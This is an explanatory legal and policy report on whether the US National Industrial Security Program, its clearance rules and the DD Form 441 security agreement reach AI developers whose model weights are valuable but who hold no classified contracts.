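# Does the National Industrial Security Program Reach AI Developers Without Classified Contracts?

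## What is the National Industrial Security Program?

The National Industrial Security Program (NISP) is the United States government's system for protecting classified information held by private organizations. President George H. W. Bush established it by executive order in January 1993. A company in the program lets the government vet staff who will see classified information, submits to security reviews, runs a program to detect insider threats and limits the influence of foreign owners. In return, it becomes eligible for classified government work.

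A company might want much the same precautions around the weights of an advanced AI model, the learned numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model. But the program applies to work involving classified information, and a company's technology is not classified just because it is valuable. An AI developer with no classified work is therefore outside the program.

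### What counts as classified, and who decides

The program's operating manual, the Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), has been a federal regulation since 2021. Under this regulation, the NISP rule for short, information becomes classified only after someone with the authority to do so determines that it needs protection against unauthorized disclosure in the interest of national security. That determination is made under the President's classification order or the Atomic Energy Act, and the government then designates the information as classified. Until that happens, even information that would do great harm in the wrong hands stays unclassified. The exception is nuclear weapons information, which the Atomic Energy Act itself classifies as Restricted Data.

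The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), a part of the National Archives that oversees classification across the executive branch, defines three levels of classified information in its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). Information is Confidential if its unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be "exceptionally grave".

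The President delegates the power to make a first, or "original", classification decision to particular federal officials. These officials record their decisions in classification guides, which list the classified elements of a subject, the level of each and how long the classification lasts. Company staff classify only derivatively, which means they carry over a decision from a classified source document, a guide or the security specification that comes with a contract. An engineer at a cleared firm can therefore mark a report Secret only if an official has already decided that its contents are Secret.

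In fiscal year 2024, ISOO examined nine classification guides from the Commerce Department, the State Department and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, and found deficiencies in eight. Three lacked specific reasons for classification or left too much of the decision to the user.

### Clearing a company and clearing a person

Before a company's employees can work with classified information, the government has to approve both the company and those employees. The company's approval is called a facility clearance, or formally an "entity eligibility determination". The Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program (NISP)* (2018), the directive on how agencies run the program, defines this as an assessment of whether an entity is eligible for access to classified information at a certain level and all lower levels. Despite the name, a facility clearance belongs to an organization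 and not simply to a building. The determination may be broad or limited to a specific contract or sponsoring agency. It does not by itself allow the company to store classified material.

A company cannot apply for its own facility clearance. A government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor the company, and the government must have a real need for it to see classified information. The government also examines whether the company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). If it is, the company stays ineligible until effective safeguards are in place.

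A personnel clearance is a finding that an individual is eligible for access to classified information. To get access, the person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know the particular information. ClearanceJobs, a trade site, reported in September 2026 that an initial Top Secret clearance for an industry employee took an average of 243 days from start to finish, and a Secret clearance took 197. More than half of each wait came after the investigation, while officials decided the case.

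The two kinds of clearance do not substitute for each other. An AI developer does not become a cleared company by hiring former intelligence officers with Top Secret clearances.

### Why one program replaced many

Before 1993, each agency that shared classified information with industry set its own security requirements. The preamble to the Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) estimates that 21 agencies had been imposing differing requirements on contractors. A firm with contracts from two agencies might need two types of safe for the same kind of document at the same classification level. Contractors passed the cost of this duplication on to the government in their prices.

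In April 1990 Bush directed the National Security Council to explore a single program that would protect secrets better and save money. Government and industry representatives worked on the plan, and Bush issued the order on January 6, 1993. An ISOO brochure from about 2002, *The National Industrial Security Program*, lists four aims: uniform procedures, mutual acceptance of clearances among agencies, fewer duplicate requirements and inspections, and lower costs. By then ISOO's contractor surveys had found progress on all four, though the Energy and Defense departments were still deadlocked over accepting each other's arrangements for Secret-level Restricted Data.

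The operative section of *Executive Order 12829* (1993) on the program's purpose refers only to classified information that the government has released, or may release, to contractors, licensees and grantees. The opening paragraph of the National Archives' text also lists preserving the nation's "economic and technological interests" among the program's aims. In context, that phrase concerns the burden on industry, although read alone it might seem to cover a valuable commercial technology such as a frontier AI model. The order's reasoning is that redundant and overlapping requirements impede those interests, so one program should replace many.

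The Office of the Director of National Intelligence became one of the agencies in charge of the program after the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 created the director's position. The Department of Homeland Security was added in February 2015, when President Obama amended the 1993 order through Executive Order 13691, an order on sharing cybersecurity information with the private sector. The department shares classified cybersecurity information with owners and operators of critical infrastructure such as banks and power plants.

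### The chain of authority

The President's order directs ISOO to write an implementing directive that binds federal agencies, subject to the approval of the National Security Council. The current version is 32 CFR Part 2004, in force since 2018. The order also directs the Secretary of Defense to issue an operating manual for the organizations that receive classified information, with the concurrence of the other agencies in charge. This manual is the NISP rule, 32 CFR Part 117. The Defense Department codified it as a regulation in a December 2020 notice that took effect on February 24, 2021.

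The chain of authority ends in documents specific to each company. An agency that awards a classified contract must include a security clause requiring compliance with the rule or an equivalent. A company that needs a facility clearance through the Defense Department also signs a security agreement, DD Form 441. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a similar form, while the Energy Department uses the contract and no separate form. The 1993 order also limits the government's power to inspect, since officials carry out direct inspection or monitoring "pursuant to the terms of a contract, license, grant, or regulation".

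Five cognizant security agencies oversee the companies: the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security. Usually one agency is responsible for each company, so that the company does not have to follow several sets of procedures, but some companies answer to more than one. The Defense Department has by far the largest share and delegates the work to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which it formed in 2019 by merging its older industrial security service with two offices that handled background investigations and clearance decisions.

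| Body | What it does in the program |
|---|---|
| National Security Council | Gives overall policy direction |
| ISOO | Issues the implementing directive, checks agencies' own rules for consistency, may review agencies and companies on site, and reports to the President each year |
| Secretary of Defense | As executive agent, issues the NISP rule and provides clearance and inspection services to agencies that are not cognizant security agencies |
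| DCSA | Runs the program day to day for the Defense Department and most other agencies |
| Department of Energy and Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Control access to information under their programs that the Atomic Energy Act classifies, and oversee the companies that hold it |
| Director of National Intelligence | Controls access to information on intelligence sources and methods |
| Department of Homeland Security | Controls the classified information in its infrastructure program, and relies on the Defense Department for other industrial security services |
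| Agency awarding the contract | Puts the security clause in the contract and gives the company its classification guidance |

ISOO's director also chairs an advisory committee of government and industry members, the NISP Policy Advisory Committee, which discusses disputed policies and recommends changes.

The order and both regulations were still in force in the summer of 2026. ISOO's *Registration Now Open for NISPPAC Public Meeting on September 2, 2026* (2026) cites Executive Order 12829, "as amended", as the source of the policies under discussion. The Code of Federal Regulations still included the NISP rule in mid-July, and the June edition included the implementing directive. The rule's opening section, amended in August 2021, now includes a longer deadline for contractors under Defense Department oversight to begin reporting foreign travel. The 1993 order covers information classified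 under a 1982 order "or any predecessor or successor order", so the program continued when later presidents replaced the 1982 order, most recently with Executive Order 13526 in 2009.

Changes to the program are under discussion. ISOO's *Public Meeting Report for the 74th Meeting* (2025) reports that in May 2025 ISOO was collecting recommendations on the program for the President. The next public meeting, in March 2026, covered an industry effort called "NISP 2.0". ISOO's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that industry members planned an AI-assisted review of the program, with experts checking the results, and expected to deliver recommendations within about four months. The Defense Department, listed in the minutes under its newer name, the Department of War, was also preparing to circulate a revision of Manual 5220.32.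 That manual sets procedures for government offices and is separate from the NISP rule that companies follow.

### The size of the program

DCSA oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities, according to *Industrial Security* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress. That count includes headquarters, divisions, subsidiaries and branch offices, so the number of separate companies is smaller. DCSA works on behalf of the Defense Department and 35 other agencies, and covers an estimated 90 to 95 percent of the federal government's classified contracts. One DCSA center oversees about 5,000 facilities, some 40 percent of the total, whose staff see classified material only at government sites or at other contractors' offices.

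Enrollment in continuous vetting, a system of automated record checks that has replaced periodic reinvestigation, is the best current indication of the size of the cleared contractor workforce. DCSA gave the figure at the advisory committee's September 2026 meeting, but accounts differ. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) put industry enrollment at about 948,000, while ClearanceJobs put it at roughly 984,000. One of them probably transposed two digits. Either figure is close to a million people, about a quarter of everyone in the system, though some may have changed employers or left cleared work. The comparable figure around 2002 was about 800,000 cleared industry personnel.

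DCSA is behind on its inspections, though it completed 4,634 security reviews in fiscal year 2025, up from 3,618 two years earlier, with 479 industrial security staff and $163.2 million. Defense Department guidance generally calls for a review every 12 or 18 months. According to the web page for GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), DCSA conducts less than 40 percent of the inspections it is required to make. DCSA officials told GAO auditors that for every year a review is delayed, they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities. In fiscal year 2025 the agency recorded 815 security violations, most of which contractors reported themselves. The violations mostly involved classified information on an unclassified system.

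DCSA asked for more inspectors in 2023, when it had the resources for required oversight of only 25 to 30 percent of cleared industry. Its preferred option would have added 230 industrial security representatives, the officials who conduct the reviews, and 164 information systems specialists. By September 2025 the Pentagon office responsible had adopted none of the options, citing a lack of data and weak links to policy requirements. DCSA did gain 76 industrial security staff in fiscal year 2025, but 42 of them went to headquarters, partly for a separate vetting duty that Congress had imposed. AI developers that entered the program under present conditions would join the same queue for inspection. In August 2026 the Defense Department sent GAO a plan to revise the review timelines and then finish a strategy for the staffing risk by the end of September 2027.

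## What makes a company subject to the program?

A company becomes subject to the National Industrial Security Program only when it has a relationship with a government agency, usually a contract, and needs access to classified information under that relationship. A company can sell unclassified software to the Pentagon for years without entering the program. If an agency shares classified information with a company's chief scientist as an individual, that alone does not make the company subject to the program.

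The program's legal texts define a company's relationship with the government very broadly, but they are much stricter about access to classified information. Both parts matter for AI developers because many already have some arrangement with the government.

### The test in the 1993 order

The National Archives text of Executive Order 12829 begins with the contracts, licenses and grants that the government issues to outside organizations. It then turns to cases where "these arrangements require access to classified information", and only there does it call for protection equivalent to the government's own. The operative sections have the same structure:

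- Section 101(a) limits the program's purpose to classified information that agencies release to contractors, licensees and grantees.
- Section 201(b) makes the operating manual apply to "the release of classified information" at every stage of contracting, from bidding to termination, and during the licensing and grant processes.
- Section 202(a) puts the Secretary of Defense in charge of inspecting contractors, licensees and grantees, but only those that need or will need access to classified information, or that store it or will store it.
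- Section 102(b)(4) lets ISOO's director review organizations on site if they have access to classified information or store it.
- Section 203(f) requires contracts, licenses and grants to comply with the program if they "involve access to classified information". Agencies also had to convert older agreements of this kind where that was feasible, economical and lawful.

An AI developer with an ordinary federal contract meets only half of the condition in each of these sections.

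The regulation that companies follow has the same limit. Under section 117.2(a)(3), the Department of Defense's NISP rule applies to industrial, educational, commercial and other private entities "granted access to classified information" by an executive agency or a foreign government. A US developer could therefore also enter the program through classified work for an allied government, but it would still need access to classified information.

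Under section 117.9(c)(1) of the rule (eCFR, *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*), a company can get or keep a facility clearance only if it needs access to classified information in connection with a legitimate government requirement. When that need ends, the cognizant security agency can terminate the clearance, or the company can request termination. After termination, the company must return its classified material or dispose of it as instructed. A developer that finishes its only classified project therefore does not stay in the program indefinitely.

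### How wide the relationship can be

The implementing directive, at section 2004.4(i) of the Code of Federal Regulations, has the broadest definition. It defines "contracts or agreements" as "any type of arrangement" between an agency and an entity, or between two agencies. Its examples include subcontracts, licenses, certificates, memoranda of understanding, programs and projects. The arrangement doesn't have to involve payment. A memorandum of understanding between an AI developer and an agency about testing a model would qualify.

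The NISP rule also mentions cooperative research and development agreements. Under these agreements, a federal laboratory contributes staff, equipment or other resources to a joint project but does not give the outside partner any funds.

A company can be subject to the program without dealing directly with an agency. The rule's definition of a subcontract includes purchase orders, leases and service agreements between contractors, as long as the work requires access to classified information. A developer could enter the program by supplying a model to a cleared defense company for a classified project.

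However, the directive uses this broad definition in provisions about access. Under section 2004.4(f), for example, companies come under a cognizant security agency's oversight when they "enter or compete to enter" contracts or agreements "to access classified information". A memorandum about unclassified testing is an agreement, but it does not meet this condition because it is not for access to classified information.

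The directive is also addressed to agencies. According to the preamble to the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program* (2018), the office's revisions to the directive "do not change requirements for industry", which are in the operating manual. An agency could not use the definition in section 2004.4(i) to impose the program's duties on a company just because the two had signed an agreement.

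### What counts as access

The Department of Defense's rule defines access as "the ability and opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information". The directive uses "or" instead of "and". Under either definition, a company can have access even if nobody on its staff reads a classified document.

Under section 117.2(a)(4), the program covers jobs that do not require any knowledge of classified information if reasonable physical security measures cannot keep the workers from seeing or hearing it. Suppose a developer sends engineers to install an unclassified AI system in a room where analysts discuss classified operations. If such measures cannot keep the engineers from overhearing, the program applies to the installation contract.

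The rule's definition of a "classified contract" covers any contract, license, agreement or grant whose performance requires access to classified information, even if the contract itself is unclassified. It also covers solicitations, negotiations before the award and activity after the contract ends.

Section 117.2(b)(1) preserves each agency's authority to give classified information to individuals it designates. This access falls outside the program and under other executive orders. For example, an agency could brief a developer's chief executive on foreign attempts to steal model weights. The chief executive would have personal obligations to protect the information, but the briefing would not subject the company's offices, staff or computer systems to the NISP rule.

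### Who counts as a contractor

Under section 117.3 of the NISP rule, a "contractor" is an entity that a cognizant security agency has found eligible for access to classified information. This is much narrower than the everyday meaning, which covers any company with a government contract. Licensees, grantees and certificate holders also count as contractors, but only if an agency has found them eligible.

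The program's central duty, in section 117.7(a), applies to contractors that meet this definition. They must protect all classified information that they possess or can access. A developer without a facility clearance does not meet the definition, even if it sells to many agencies.

The rule's use of "contractor" is not entirely consistent. Section 117.9(e) allows "contractors" to designate employees who will need classified information to prepare a bid, and the government processes those employees for clearances at the same time as the company, so some of these companies do not have clearances yet. But even this looser usage covers only companies seeking access for a particular piece of government business.

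Which legal entity needs access also matters. A large AI developer might set up a subsidiary for its government work. The government processes a parent and its subsidiary separately, and the parent normally needs a clearance at the same level as the subsidiary's or higher. But under the directive in the Code of Federal Regulations, if the subsidiary will do all the classified work, the cognizant security agency may formally exclude the parent from access instead of clearing it. The subsidiary would then be in the program, while the parent, which might well hold the most valuable model weights, would not be cleared.

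A prime contractor that hands all its classified work to subcontractors needs a clearance at least as high as theirs, even if none of its own staff will see anything classified.

### How the rule becomes binding on a company

The Department of Defense wrote in the preamble to the 2020 notice that industry must comply with the operating manual "when bound by contract". The preamble's cost analysis adds that contractors must follow the program's procedures when the standard security clause, or an equivalent, imposes them. By this description, the manual is a federal regulation that applies through contracts, unlike a pollution or workplace safety rule, which binds companies directly.

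The standard clause, *52.204-2 Security Requirements* (2021), comes from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for government purchasing. Under paragraph (a), it applies only "to the extent that this contract involves access" to Confidential, Secret or Top Secret information. Paragraph (b) requires the company to comply with its security agreement, DD Form 441, and with the NISP rule. Paragraph (d) requires it to put similar terms into any subcontract that involves such access.

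The government is reorganizing these provisions. The newer purchasing text in *FAR Overhaul* moves the program's provisions to Part 40 and renumbers the security clause as 52.240-92. LexBlog's *Proposed FAR Part 40 Rule* (2026) describes a summer 2026 proposal to make Part 40 a permanent regulation. Under the newer text, contracting officers must review every proposed solicitation for whether bidders or contractors may need access to classified information, and must insert the clause if the contract "may require" such access.

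That wording means the clause can appear in a contract that turns out to involve no classified work. The established version of the clause has no effect in such a contract, because it applies only to the extent that the contract involves access to classified information. A developer therefore does not join the program just by signing a software contract that includes the clause among its standard terms.

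An unclassified contract can also change during performance. If the government changes the security requirements and this affects the company's costs or other terms, the established clause entitles the company to an adjustment of the contract. An alternate version for research contracts with universities and other educational institutions covers unclassified work that later becomes classified. The institution must make every reasonable effort to continue. If it cannot, it notifies the contracting officer. After 15 days without a solution, it can ask for termination, which the officer must grant in whole or in part. A university AI laboratory with such a contract could therefore leave the contract rather than become a classified facility, though it would have to keep protecting any classified material in the meantime.

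### Arguments for a wider reach

Three phrases in the order and the rule might seem to extend the program to developers with no classified work.

Section 101(a) of the order covers current, prospective and former contractors, licensees and grantees. On a loose reading, "prospective" includes almost every AI developer, because almost any of them might win a federal contract one day.

But the word "prospective" has a simpler explanation. A company may need classified details to prepare a bid, and it may still have classified documents after the work is finished. Under the preamble to the Department of Defense's rule, a company may keep copies of government material for two years after a contract ends unless the agency objects, and the contract's security specification remains in effect for that time. The words "prospective" and "former" let the program protect classified information before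 and after a contract as well as during it. Even if every developer counted as a prospective contractor, section 202(a) of the order would still limit inspection to those that need or store classified information, or will do so.

In practice, many actual bidders stay outside the program too. The preamble advises agencies to plan their purchases so that bidding does not require classified access. When agencies do this, the government processes only the winner for a clearance.

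A better argument comes from the catch-all at the end of section 117.2(a)(4). It extends the rule to "any other situation" in which classified information, or information from a foreign government, goes to a contractor and needs protection but "is not released under a contract, license, certificate or grant". This removes the requirement, found in other provisions, that a particular contract cover the information.

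The catch-all still requires that someone have furnished the information to the company. It also refers to a "contractor", which the rule defines as a company that already has a clearance. For example, a cleared company that receives a classified warning about a threat to its facility must protect the warning just as it protects its contract documents, even though the warning is unrelated to any of its contracts.

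A developer that has received no classified information is outside the catch-all even if "contractor" has its everyday meaning here, as it arguably could, since the rule sometimes uses the word loosely. That meaning would extend the catch-all to an uncleared supplier that had received classified information from an agency. But this should happen only through a mistake or a violation, because section 117.9(a)(4) does not permit a company or its employees to have access before the government has cleared the company. A developer's model weights do not bring it within the catch-all, because the developer made them and the government did not furnish them. Whether weights could become classified in some other way is a separate question of classification law.

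The last argument relies on section 203(f) of the order, which lists regulations alongside contracts, licenses and grants as a basis for inspections. If a regulation is enough, perhaps an agency could write one that authorizes inspections of AI developers.

The full sentence is narrower, covering inspections of contractors, licensees and grantees that are "specified by this order". The order specifies inspections only for organizations with a connection to classified information. A regulation can set out how those inspections work, but section 203(f) does not let an agency add a new group of companies to inspect. Under section 203(b), an agency's own rules must also be consistent with the order. If they are not, section 102(b)(3) directs ISOO's director to require a change. The agency could appeal to the National Security Council, and its rule would stay in effect until the council decided.

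The inspection provisions in the NISP rule also make little sense for an uncleared company. Under section 117.7(h), security reviews are meant to verify that a contractor is protecting classified information and following the rule. A company must take part to keep its eligibility for access, but a developer without a clearance has no such eligibility.

An agency might be able to require similar inspections under another law, and the President could try to amend the order. Either step would need its own legal authority, which the current wording of section 203(f) does not provide.

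### Four AI developers

The table applies the test to four imaginary companies. All have trained powerful models whose weights would be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

| Developer | What the program requires | When this starts | Provision that decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no federal ties | Nothing | It does not start | Section 117.9(c)(1) of the rule: no government requirement for access |
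| Sells unclassified software to an agency | Nothing | Only if the work later comes to involve classified access | Paragraph (a) of the FAR security clause: no access under the contract |
| Needs classified briefings to prepare a bid | A clearance, then protection of the information it receives | During the solicitation, before any briefing | Sections 117.2(a)(4) and 117.9(a)(10) of the rule |
| Has won a classified contract | Full compliance with the rule | With its security agreement and clearance, before classified work begins | Paragraph (b) of the FAR security clause, and section 117.7(a) of the rule |

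DCSA has no basis under the NISP rule to inspect the offices or vet the staff of a developer with no federal ties, however capable its model is. The developer also could not get a clearance without a sponsor, even if it asked for one.

The software seller does have security obligations under other rules. Under *FAR Overhaul*, a contract includes a basic safeguarding clause if the company's computer systems may hold federal contract information. Commercial off-the-shelf products are exempt. Federal contract information is nonpublic information that the government provides, or that the company generates for the government, under a contract to develop or deliver a product or service. Weights the developer trained earlier for its general customers would not ordinarily fit this definition.

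The seller might also handle controlled unclassified information, a category of sensitive government information below the classified levels. Under section 117.7(h)(1)(iii) of the Department of Defense's rule, compliance with the requirements for protecting that information is not part of the program. Officials may check compliance during a program review only if the company is already in the program because it needs classified access, its classified contract covers such information, and it has received guidance on how the assessment will work.

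Foreign ownership rules may soon apply to some companies without classified contracts. DCSA currently deals with a contractor's foreign ownership, control or influence only when a contract requires access to classified information, according to McGuireWoods' *DoW Proposed Rule Would Impose New FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026). A rule the Defense Department proposed in May 2026 would change this for many of its contracts worth more than $5 million. National Law Review's *CUI, FOCI, Quantum, and CMMC* (2026) explains that companies would submit ownership information to DCSA before the award and report certain changes within three business days. Commercial products and services would generally be exempt, although a senior official could require disclosure for some contracts involving sensitive data, systems or processes. An affected AI developer would deal with DCSA,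 the program's main agency, and use its foreign-ownership form, but would remain outside the program.

The timing for the bidder depends on when it needs the classified information. If it needs the briefings to compete, the contracting agency or a cleared company can sponsor it during the solicitation. The bidder then has to provide documents, appoint security officials and submit its key managers for investigation. Its engineers cannot attend a briefing until both they and the company are cleared.

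The clearance process may take longer than the competition for the contract. If the company did not cause the delay by failing to cooperate, the directive in the Code of Federal Regulations allows the contracting agency to ask for the clearance work to continue so that the company can qualify for future classified contracts. If the company gets its clearance but no classified contract, the cognizant security agency terminates the clearance, so one unsuccessful bid does not give a developer a permanent place in the program.

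A company can win a classified contract before it has a clearance. Under section 2004.32(b)(4) of the directive, it can start on the unclassified parts but must wait for its clearance before performing the rest. If the cognizant security agency allows it, the contracting agency can request a clearance limited to that contract. According to the eCFR, the contracting agency must explain in its request the compelling need for the limited clearance and formally accept the risk.

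In September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which helps the military adopt commercial technology, announced a plan to test a new type of contract that would get startups through the clearance process faster (Vincent, 2026, *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances*). Startups would still need a contract to use this faster route.

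## What does a company agree to when it signs DD Form 441?

DD Form 441 is a two-page security agreement between a company and the United States government. A company that signs it agrees to run a security system that meets the NISP rule, to let officials review that system, and to pay the cost unless another contract covers it. DCSA signs on behalf of the Defense Department and the other agencies that use its services. The form does not name a particular contract, so one agreement covers all of the company's classified work for those agencies.

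A company signs DD Form 441 after a sponsor requests a facility clearance for it, while DCSA is processing the request. An AI developer with no prospect of classified work never reaches that step.

### From sponsorship to clearance

Section 117.9(a)(10) bars a company from applying for its own clearance, so its sponsor has to show DCSA why the company needs classified information. According to Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a July 2026 guide from a recruitment site for cleared workers, an agency making a request after a contract award must send the statement of work and a DD Form 254, which sets out the contract's classification requirements. During bidding, the agency must send details of the solicitation and its authorization for pre-award access. DCSA often rejects requests that show no obvious need for classified access.

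DCSA also drops facility clearance cases where the contract requires only background checks or access to a base or government computers. An AI developer therefore cannot get a facility clearance just because its engineers need passes to a military base.

Once DCSA accepts the request, it sends the company a welcome email. The company must submit its governance documents and forms, including DD Form 441, within 20 days of that email. It must submit fingerprints and investigation requests for its key managers within 45 days of the email.

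To be eligible under section 117.9(c) of the eCFR, a company must do more than show a need for access. It must be organized under US law, or the law of a recognized tribe, and located in the United States or its territories. It also needs a record of integrity in its business dealings and enough cleared employees to carry out the rule. A British AI developer could not meet these conditions itself and would need an eligible American subsidiary.

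The company also completes Standard Form 328, the Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests, where it reports its foreign owners, directors, contracts, debts and income. DCSA wants a chart that traces ownership up to whoever controls the ultimate parent. Jones reports that companies often send a staff chart instead. A developer with several layers of investment funds above it would have to trace each layer.

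Three officials must hold clearances at the company's own level:

- The senior management official has ultimate authority over the facility's operations. At a small developer this would usually be the chief executive.
- The facility security officer supervises day-to-day protection of classified information.
- The insider threat program senior official sets up and runs the insider-threat program.

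One employee may fill more than one of these positions, but only US citizens may hold them unless circumstances are exceptional. A developer with a foreign chief executive would therefore probably have to give someone else real authority over its cleared operations.

The list of key managers also includes majority owners and anyone else who can influence the company's management or its classified work. DCSA decides whether each of them needs a clearance. If someone doesn't need one, the company's board can pass a resolution formally excluding that person from classified information. The resolution must also state that the person's position does not allow them to harm the company's performance of classified contracts.

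When these steps are complete, DCSA decides whether to grant the clearance. To keep classified material on its premises, the company needs separate approval, under section 117.9(a)(6), of its ability to safeguard the material. Officials must also authorize any company computer system before it processes classified information. Without these approvals, a newly cleared developer might have to run its model for a classified project on government premises.

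### How long clearance takes

DCSA does not publish an average time for facility clearances. Jones quotes the agency as saying it is "unable to provide a timeline due to many variables". In December 2025 DCSA reported that it handled about 1,500 to 1,700 packages a year and returned 67 percent because something was missing or incomplete. It had 247 cases pending in fiscal year 2025, down from 307 and 482 in earlier years, but these figures do not measure how long any company waited.

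Under its strategic plan, DCSA (2026) aims to finish 90 percent of facility clearance and foreign-ownership vetting cases within 14 calendar days of receiving a package, and the rest within 30 days. The target covers the period to fiscal year 2028.

The target looks ambitious given how long key managers wait for their own clearances. ClearanceJobs reports that a Secret clearance in industry takes an average of 59 days for the investigation and another 117 days for the decision. If a company's managers start without clearances, DCSA could hardly finish in two weeks unless it grants an interim clearance or counts the managers' investigations separately. Section 117.9(h) allows interim facility clearances at the agency's sole discretion.

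### The terms of the form

The form begins with recitals, or background statements. In the Department of Defense (2020) text, they describe a company that has sold, or may sell, the government supplies or services necessary to national security. They give the agreement's purpose as preventing leaks of classified information, sabotage and "any other acts detrimental to the security of the United States", a phrase that could describe the theft of model weights. But the company's obligations are in the six numbered sections, and the main one refers to the NISP rule.

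In Section I, the company agrees to run "a system of security controls" that meets the requirements of the rule, which becomes part of the agreement. The government can revise the rule when it decides that national security requires a change, and it only has to notify the company. The two sides can also agree to adapt the rule to the company's business.

The agreement also binds the government. It must tell the company in writing which information is classified and at what level, and choose the least restrictive level that gives proper protection. It agrees to clear eligible employees who need access. The company must check that a subcontractor has a current facility clearance before sharing classified information with it.

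Under Section II, on security reviews, government representatives may review the company's procedures, methods and facilities "at reasonable intervals". They must report any deficiencies they find to the company in writing.

Under Section III, both sides must consent in writing to changes to the agreement itself, but not to changes to the rule. A company could therefore later have duties that did not exist when it signed. If it objects, its main option is to leave the agreement.

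Under **Section IV (termination)**, either side can end the agreement with 30 days' written notice, but the terms continue for as long as the company has classified information. A developer that gives notice on June 1 is still bound in August if it still has a classified test report in its safe.

Under Section V, the form replaces any earlier security or secrecy agreement between the company and the government on the same subject, but it does not replace security terms in existing supply or service contracts.

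Under Section VI, the government commits no money and is not liable for the company's costs under the agreement, though other written contracts may provide for security costs. A developer that hires a security officer and builds a secure room in the hope of future classified work cannot recover the expense under DD Form 441.

The form has no schedule of fines or damages, and it does not mention model weights, trade secrets or any other category of valuable unclassified technology.

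The Department of War's *DoW Forms Management Program* lists March 1, 2020, as the date of the current edition of DD Form 441. The form cites a regulation that the department published nine months later, so its wording evidently changed without an update to the date. DCSA announced a renewal of the form in December 2022 and told companies that had signed an earlier version that they did not need to sign again.

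### A voluntary agreement

In its September 2025 filing for the required White House approval of DD Form 441, the Department of Defense (2025) describes the form as "legally binding" but voluntary. No law requires a company to sign, but DCSA cannot issue a facility clearance until the company does. Signing does not guarantee a clearance or a contract.

The department expects companies to complete 3,291 of these forms a year, at 14 minutes each, not counting the work of complying with the agreement. It values the time at $23.16 per form, based on a chief executive's typical hourly wage. The total of 4,423 responses in the Federal Register's *Proposed Collection; Comment Request* (2025) also includes DD Form 441-1, a companion form that extends the agreement to branch offices.

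Jones reports that DCSA issued 1,132 facility clearances in fiscal year 2025, about a third of the expected number of forms. Part of the difference comes from companies that must sign again after a significant change in ownership, name or structure. Part probably also comes from applicants who sign but never finish the process.

The person who signs does not need a background check. The department still requires a handwritten signature partly because its digital signature system is open only to people who have passed at least a basic government check. A signed form is therefore not evidence that the government has vetted the company or anyone in it.

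### The duties that come with the form

The form incorporates the Department of Defense's whole NISP rule, so most of what the company agrees to do is in that rule. The table lists the main duties in sections 117.7 and 117.8 and the people or information each one covers.

| Duty | What the company must do | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Security officials | Appoint the three cleared officials, and a systems security manager if it processes classified information on its own computers | The company's compliance with the rule |
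| Insider-threat program | Gather, combine and report information that may point to an insider threat | Cleared personnel |
| Reports about employees | Report adverse information, suspicious contacts, and changes such as a departure or new citizenship | Mainly employees eligible for classified access |
| Reports about the company | Report changes in ownership, key managers or foreign interests | Anything that may affect the facility clearance |
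| Reports to the FBI | Report actual, probable or possible espionage, sabotage, terrorism or subversive activities | All the company's locations |
| Loss and compromise | Investigate, report what happened and state what it has done to prevent a repeat | Classified information |
| Cooperation | Arrange private interviews and provide personnel, security and insider-threat records | Official reviews, and investigations of people or of the protection of classified information |
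| Self-inspection | Inspect its own security at least once a year, with a written certification from the senior management official | The security program, including classified activity and the insider-threat program |
| Training and discipline | Train cleared employees and apply graduated penalties for violations | Cleared employees and violations of the rule |

Officials may arrive unannounced for a security review and examine employees and any area or container under the company's control. The senior management official can assign tasks to others but remains accountable for the facility's management and operations.

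The insider-threat program has a gap that matters for model weights. The rule defines an insider as "cleared contractor personnel" with authorized access to government or company resources. If an uncleared researcher at a cleared AI developer copies an unclassified model to a personal drive, the researcher is not an insider under this definition, even though many companies would call this insider theft. The rule's definition of an insider threat can include harm to the company's own information, but only to the extent that the harm affects the company's obligations to protect classified information.

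The duty to report to the FBI is broader. If a cleared developer learns that a foreign intelligence service may be trying to steal its weights, it must promptly send a written report to the nearest FBI field office and a copy to its cognizant security agency. This duty applies even if the weights are unclassified and no classified work takes place at that location. However, it does not require the developer to protect unclassified weights in any particular way.

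A company can ask the government to waive a provision that is impractical for it. It must explain why, propose alternative protection and say how long the waiver would last. The company must follow the original provision until the government approves the request.

### Limits on foreign influence

The rule provides several arrangements for mitigating foreign ownership, control or influence, depending on how much power the foreign interest has.

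If a foreign investor has too few voting shares to elect a director and no other right to board representation, a board resolution may be enough. In it, the board acknowledges the foreign interest and confirms that the investor will not have access to classified information. If the investor has a right to board representation but not effective control, the company needs a security control agreement, which puts cleared US citizens in charge of security matters.

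A company under effective foreign control can use a special security agreement, which gives the foreign owner a voice in the business but restricts the owner's access and influence. A company with this agreement faces extra scrutiny if its work involves "proscribed information", which includes Top Secret information, Restricted Data and certain intelligence and communications secrets. The company can instead use a voting trust or a proxy agreement, under which the owner gives up most of its control to cleared US citizens whom the government has approved.

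These obligations continue after a company is cleared. Under section 117.8(c)(7), a company must report talks that may reasonably lead to foreign ownership or control. A cleared AI developer might therefore have to tell DCSA about a very large overseas investment while still negotiating it. Under its 2026 plan, DCSA aims to put any necessary mitigation in place within an average of 45 days after an agency selects the contractor or DCSA makes its risk decision.

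### The contract clause and DD Form 254

A company receives work and classified information through a separate contract, not through DD Form 441, and that contract has its own security documents.

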